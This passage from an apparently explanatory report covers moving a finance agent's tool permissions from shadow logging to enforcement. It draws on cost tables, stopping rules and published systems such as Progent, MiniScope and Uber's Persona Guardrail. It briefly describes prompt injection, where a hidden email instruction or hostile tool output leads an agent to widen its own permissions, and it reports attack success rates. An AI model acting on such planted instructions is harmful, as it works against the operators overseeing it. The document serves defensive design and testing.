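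The groups behave alike until the first denial or would-be denial, so sessions that never reach one add only noise, and the team can compare just those that do. Suppose 10% of sessions reach one. A fall of 3 points overall then means a fall of 30 points among those sessions, say from 90% to 60%. By the formula, each group needs 29 such sessions, so the team would have to run about 580 sessions in all, which would take 16 days. The formula is only approximate for groups this small, so it would be prudent to collect twice as many.

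The shortcut is valid only if the software logs the first would-be denial in the shadow group in exactly the same way as the first denial in the enforcement group, and if neither the agent nor the customer can tell the groups apart before that point. The team should still compare the other 90% of sessions between the groups, because a difference there would mean that something besides the denials differs, such as slower responses from the enforcing gateway.

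Chance differences can be large even in a careful comparison. In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, the largest Qwen model appeared to do worse when denials came with reasons. It solved 43 tasks only when denials came without reasons, and 30 only when they came with them. But in 35 of those 43 tasks, the agent was never denied anything in the run where denials would have included reasons, so the reasons could not have caused the failure.

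### Changes that make the record out of date

A shadow record and a randomised comparison both describe one configuration of an agent doing one mix of work. Small changes to the text a model reads can have large effects on its behaviour. In *Mind the GAP*, the choice of system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by between 21 and 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

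The wording of tool descriptions can also affect an agent's behaviour. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what agents do when a call times out and they do not know whether it went through. An agent can safely repeat a payment if it reuses the original key, a code that lets the payment system recognise a duplicate. When the researchers labelled a second, unnecessary key "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in 10 of 40 decisions. When they labelled it "Alternative key string", Luna did so in 39 of 40. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time with either label. A team that edits its tool descriptions after the observation period could therefore change how the agent behaves without changing any rules.

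The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the model. When Davidovich and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI's Codex to xAI's Grok Build, its success rate without any restrictions fell from 71.9% to 34.5%. An operator who makes a similar switch effectively has a new agent, even if the log shows the same model name.

The finance team can store the versions of the model, prompt, tool descriptions and connecting software with every trace. When any of these changes, the team can replay earlier tasks and compare how many run into a denial and what the agent does next.

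Users will also change their behavior, partly because of the rules. Once customers learn that refunds above $200 go to a person, some will phone the office and others will ask for smaller amounts. The agent will then receive fewer requests for large refunds than it did in shadow mode. A drop in denials could mean that the agent has adapted, that customers have, or that people with legitimate claims have stopped asking.

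## When is there enough evidence to start enforcing?

A shadow record goes out of date as the agent and its users change, so a team can't keep observing until it is certain. For each kind of action, the team has to decide whether the evidence is good enough given how much harm a mistake could do.

### Why no single window suits every action

Let q be the chance that a call is one the policy should stop, W the cost of a wrongful permission and D the cost of a wrongful denial. The team can also hold a call until a person approves it. Approval costs R in time and delay, and the reviewer approves a share m of the bad calls by mistake. If reviewers approve every legitimate call, the average costs per call are:

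- allow: qW
- block: (1 − q)D
- ask for approval: R + qmW

The table applies this to the finance agent, with R at $3 and m at 5%. The refund rates come from the reviews described earlier, and the other figures are invented.

| Action | q | W | D | Allow | Block | Ask for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | 0.1% | $50 | $5 | **$0.05** | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| Refund up to $200 | 1% | $100 | $20 | **$1.00** | $19.80 | $3.05 |
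| Refund above $200 | 15% | $300 | $20 | $45.00 | $17.00 | **$5.25** |
| Delete a record | 1% | $50,000 | $10 | $500.00 | **$9.90** | $28.00 |

The costs also determine how much evidence each decision needs. Allowing invoice reads costs less than asking for approval if fewer than about 6% of the reads are improper. By the rule of three, 50 reviewed reads with no improper ones are enough to show that the rate is below this threshold. If the reads come from different sessions, the team can collect them in two days.

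Allowing deletions is cheaper than blocking them only if fewer than 0.02% are improper, and showing that would take 15,000 reviewed deletions with no improper ones. The agent made no deletions in 14 days. For the month-end export, suppose wrongly blocking it costs $2,000 because the accounts are late, and wrongly allowing it costs $50,000. The team would then need to see 78 exports with no improper ones, which would take six and a half years. Two weeks is far too short for exports, though it is more than the team needs for reads.

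### Deciding when to stop observing

An observation period of fixed length is easy to plan and can cover known dates such as the month-end, but a quiet two weeks may contain few refunds. Stopping after a fixed number of calls gives a known statistical limit for any action the team named in advance, though a busy agent may reach that number before the month-end.

A team that uses evidence-based criteria instead writes down what it needs to know about each rule and stops when it knows it. For the $200 refund limit, the conditions might be:

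- Reviewers have judged every would-be denial and a random sample of the refunds that the rule did not flag.
- The chosen outcome is the cheapest across the whole range of error rates compatible with the reviews.
- The team has observed or rehearsed every known occasion for large refunds.
- A test refund of $250 registers as a would-be denial.

The second condition can hold with little data. Six of the 40 refunds above $200 were bad, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 6% to 30%. Asking for approval costs the least at both ends of that interval, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision.

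The team should set these conditions before it looks at the log. Suppose it decides to enforce a rule after the first week with no would-be denials. If the rule would block legitimate calls at random, once a week on average, any given week has a 37% chance of having none. The chance of at least one such week in eight is 97%, so the team would almost certainly enforce the rule. It should instead count would-be denials over the whole period. It should also set a deadline, after which it blocks the action or requires approval if the conditions are still not met.

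### Deriving permissions from the task

A team can also set permissions by working out what the task requires, without any record of the agent's behaviour. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task alone. If the request concerns invoice 1142, the policy might let the agent read only that invoice. The policy is default-deny, so it covers a new tool from its first day.

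The agent may learn something during the task that changes what it needs, so the model can propose updates. Before an update takes effect, a solver, which is software that checks logical statements, compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update that would allow any new call needs approval. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the update then restricts messages to that name. If a hidden instruction in an email leads the model to add a tool for sending mail, the solver detects that the update would allow new calls.

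Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. Without updates, the first policy reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%.

In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the results measure only how well GPT-4o wrote policies. With human review, the AgentDojo figure fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would reject malicious recipients.

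*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may cause Progent's updates to relax the policy. The solver and a careful approver address this, but an operator who approves everything automatically is still exposed.

Progent also assumes that the user's request is benign, but some of the customers who send requests to the finance agent are fraudsters. A policy written from a fraudster's complaint might permit the refund the fraudster wants. Progent lets operators add fixed rules that the task policy can't override, and the finance team would need them for its refund limit and its list of export recipients.

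*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimisation program, rather than a model, to choose an agent's permissions. The program works with OAuth scopes, the bundles of permissions that services such as Gmail offer to outside applications. The agent submits its plan, and the program finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in it. The user approves any scope the agent does not already have.

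When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the best set in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 7% to the running time. Another language model wrote the test requests, because real ones were not publicly available.

MiniScope does not prevent harmful calls within a scope the user has approved, such as emailing a thief when the scope covers sending email. There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions, a possibility that MiniScope's designers do not discuss, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). For example, the agent might be able to confirm a payment from either the bank feed or the customer's account history. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is less sensitive.

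It is hard to say which system would suit an operator better. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for judging such systems, and recommends counting wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

### Rehearsals and forbidden requests

The finance team can run the month-end export on a test copy of the accounts instead of waiting for the end of the month. A few runs would show which tools the agent uses and where it gets the accountant's address. The team can then write a rule for the export and check that the rule allows those runs.

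The team also needs to test calls that the policy should block. If a rule depends only on the current call, the team can send a forbidden call directly to the gateway on the test system. The software gives the same verdict on that call every time, so one test is enough. Testing whether the agent can be tricked into making the call takes many attempts, because the agent's behaviour varies.

The forbidden requests should include ordinary requests meant for a different agent. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe software at Uber that uses a language model to check messages to and from customer-facing agents. They tested it by sending agents requests that were valid for a different agent, such as a banking request sent to an agent that handles travel.

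With only a general description of the agent's job, the software caught 92.6% of attacks but only 57.3% of out-of-scope messages. With a revised list of permitted purposes, it caught 97.0% and 93.5%, respectively. A list of forbidden purposes alone caught 14.5% of the out-of-scope messages. A test containing only obvious attacks would not have shown most of this difference. To test out-of-scope messages, the finance team could use requests from the personnel department, such as a request for an employee's salary history.

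### Asking a person about unfamiliar calls

Some legitimate calls will be of kinds that nobody observed, rehearsed or wrote a rule for. Under strict default-deny, the agent can't make them. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe software with three outcomes, which it applies in this order:

1. Deny the call if any matching rule forbids it.
2. Send it to a person if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
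3. Otherwise, allow it.

When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed the provision for unknown actions, the software wrongly allowed 12.8% of their synthetic test cases, compared with none when the provision was in place.

For the finance agent, the estimated missing mass of 0.4% means a person would review about 40 unfamiliar calls a fortnight, or three a day. Reviewing every call would mean more than 700 a day. If reviewers write a rule for each new kind of call, they should get fewer requests over time. Each rule should be narrow, because approving one export to a new auditor doesn't justify allowing exports to any recipient.

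### Three published rollout designs

Three papers from 2026 describe how to move a policy from observation to enforcement.

At Uber, Pal and colleagues test each new policy offline on three sets of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks and difficult cases, and samples of live traffic. The policy must meet preset thresholds on all three. They keep the examples that prompted a change separate from those that test it, and put near-duplicates in the same group, so a policy can't pass just because it was fitted to the test examples. After a person approves the policy, it runs in shadow mode on a sample of traffic and then under staged enforcement, where it takes effect on a limited share of runs. If results get worse, the old policy stays in force or is restored.

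Pal and colleagues measure errors by having people judge the cases where a stronger model disagrees with the software, along with a sample where the two agree. They do not count disagreements between the shadow policy and the active one as errors. In production, the software wrongly blocks less than 1% of messages and wrongly allows less than 2%. These rates describe the software after the whole procedure, so they don't show how much shadow mode or staged enforcement contributed. They also cover only messages, since the software does not inspect tool calls.

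PayPal's gateway, built on the open-source proxy Envoy, also runs new controls in shadow mode first. Sasidharan and colleagues write that administrators can also test a draft rule against current usage, introduce it to a small group for a fixed period, and warn users when they reach a threshold such as 90% of a limit.

A monthly cap on the finance agent's refunds, like PayPal's spending caps, would count money the agent had already paid out that month, so it could block the next refund as soon as enforcement began. Starting the cap on the first of the month would avoid this. Sasidharan and colleagues support the procedure with their experience at one large company. They measured the gateway's speed and reliability but did not test whether shadow mode prevented mistakes.

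Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose four steps. First, the software logs actions. Second, it computes verdicts in shadow mode while reviewers examine any that differ from existing practice. Third, it enforces narrow permissions and prohibitions for actions the team understands well, and sends ambiguous ones to a person. Finally, the team expands coverage once it understands how decisions have changed and how many reviews there are. This proposal comes closest to choosing a separate stopping point for each action, but they have not tested it in a deployment.

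Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested only the software's decisions. The software was 98.9% accurate on 60,000 synthetic cases, whose correct answers came from the same kind of rules that it applies. On 150 constructed cases that two people labelled independently, it never wrongly permitted an action, but it sent 30 cases to human review that both people would have allowed. The researchers report this as 20% of all cases, but it is 37.5% of the 80 cases that should have been allowed.

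### Tired reviewers and longer exposure

Such caution may carry its own risks. Zhu and colleagues say that confirming every call often leads to decision fatigue, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that overloaded teams may bypass the check or approve requests without much thought. Even MiniScope, which aims to reduce interruptions, had a confirmation rate of 18% to 60% in a simulated three months of Gmail use, depending on the type of user. If the same rates applied to the finance agent's 36 sessions a day, reviewers would get about 6 to 22 requests daily.

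The number of approval requests depends on the design, however. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Even when the approver accepted every request, attacks succeeded only 1.0% of the time, because the model seldom proposed a dangerous expansion of the policy. Careless approval would do more harm where the reviewer is the only safeguard.

The finance team can measure reviewers' fatigue by planting forbidden requests in their queue and counting how many they approve. At the costs in the table, requiring approval for large refunds is cheaper than blocking them as long as reviewers approve less than about 31% of the bad ones. If reviewers approve a larger share of the planted requests, the team should shorten the queue or block large refunds.

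Staged enforcement also leaves some sessions unprotected for longer. Suppose a team runs 250 sessions a week and enforces a rule on 10% of them in the first week, 50% in the second, and all of them after that. Over the first two weeks, 350 sessions run without the rule. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack that the rule would have stopped, there is about a 30% chance that at least one attack succeeds.

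The team can reduce this danger by staging only the rules whose wrongful denials would do serious harm. It can block deletions everywhere at once with little loss. For refunds, it can enforce a temporary ceiling of $1,000 on every session while it tests the lower limit. Some exposure remains, but it also provides some evidence, because the team can apply the lower limit to sessions at random and compare them with the rest.

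### A plan for the finance agent

The finance team can now decide what to do about each action.

| Action | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a record | None in the window, and no assigned task requires it | Block from the first day |
| Read an invoice | 6,000 calls, with no improper reads in a reviewed sample of 50 | Allow |
| Refund up to $200 | 1,160 calls, with about 1% bad in a reviewed sample | Allow |
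| Refund above $200 | 40 calls, of which six were bad | Ask for approval |
| Export the accounts | Deliberate runs on a test copy | Allow to the accountant at month-end, and block all other recipients from the first day |
| Query the whole database | 30 calls, all during an outage | Ask for approval |
| Any kind not listed or seen | None | Ask for approval |

Before the observation period starts, the team removes the delete permission from the agent's database account, so that blocking deletions does not depend on the gateway alone. The team also starts enforcing the list of export recipients and the temporary $1,000 ceiling. The other rules run in shadow mode for 14 days while reviewers judge the samples and the team rehearses the export.

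On day 15, the team starts to enforce the permissions for reads and small refunds and to require approval for large refunds and unfamiliar calls, at first on 10% of sessions. A staff member watches the first real month-end export because the test copy may differ from the live accounts.

Once enforcement covers every session, reviewers can expect about three large refunds and three unfamiliar calls a day, or half an hour's work at five minutes each. The requests won't arrive evenly, and another outage could bring 30 database queries in an afternoon. So the team needs a second reviewer and a rule for requests that nobody answers. An unanswered request should expire without approval, and the agent should tell the customer that the case is waiting for a person.

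### What should reopen observation

A new model, prompt, tool or tool description should trigger a new observation period for the rules it could affect. So should a new group of customers, such as those in another country. The current policy can stay in force while a revised copy runs in shadow mode. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend replaying a fixed set of cases through both versions and listing every call that the revised policy would newly allow, deny or send to review.

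The team can also set triggers based on the live record. If unfamiliar calls arrive independently at an average of 20 a week, more than 30 would arrive by chance in only about one week in 75, so a week like that is a good reason to check whether the agent's work has changed. The team should reopen a rule after one confirmed theft, or one wrongful denial that delays the accounts, without waiting for a pattern.

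At Uber, signals such as new attacks or confirmed errors start an investigation but never change the active policy automatically. The finance team should do the same. If software raised the refund limit whenever customers complained about denials, a fraudster could get a higher limit by complaining.
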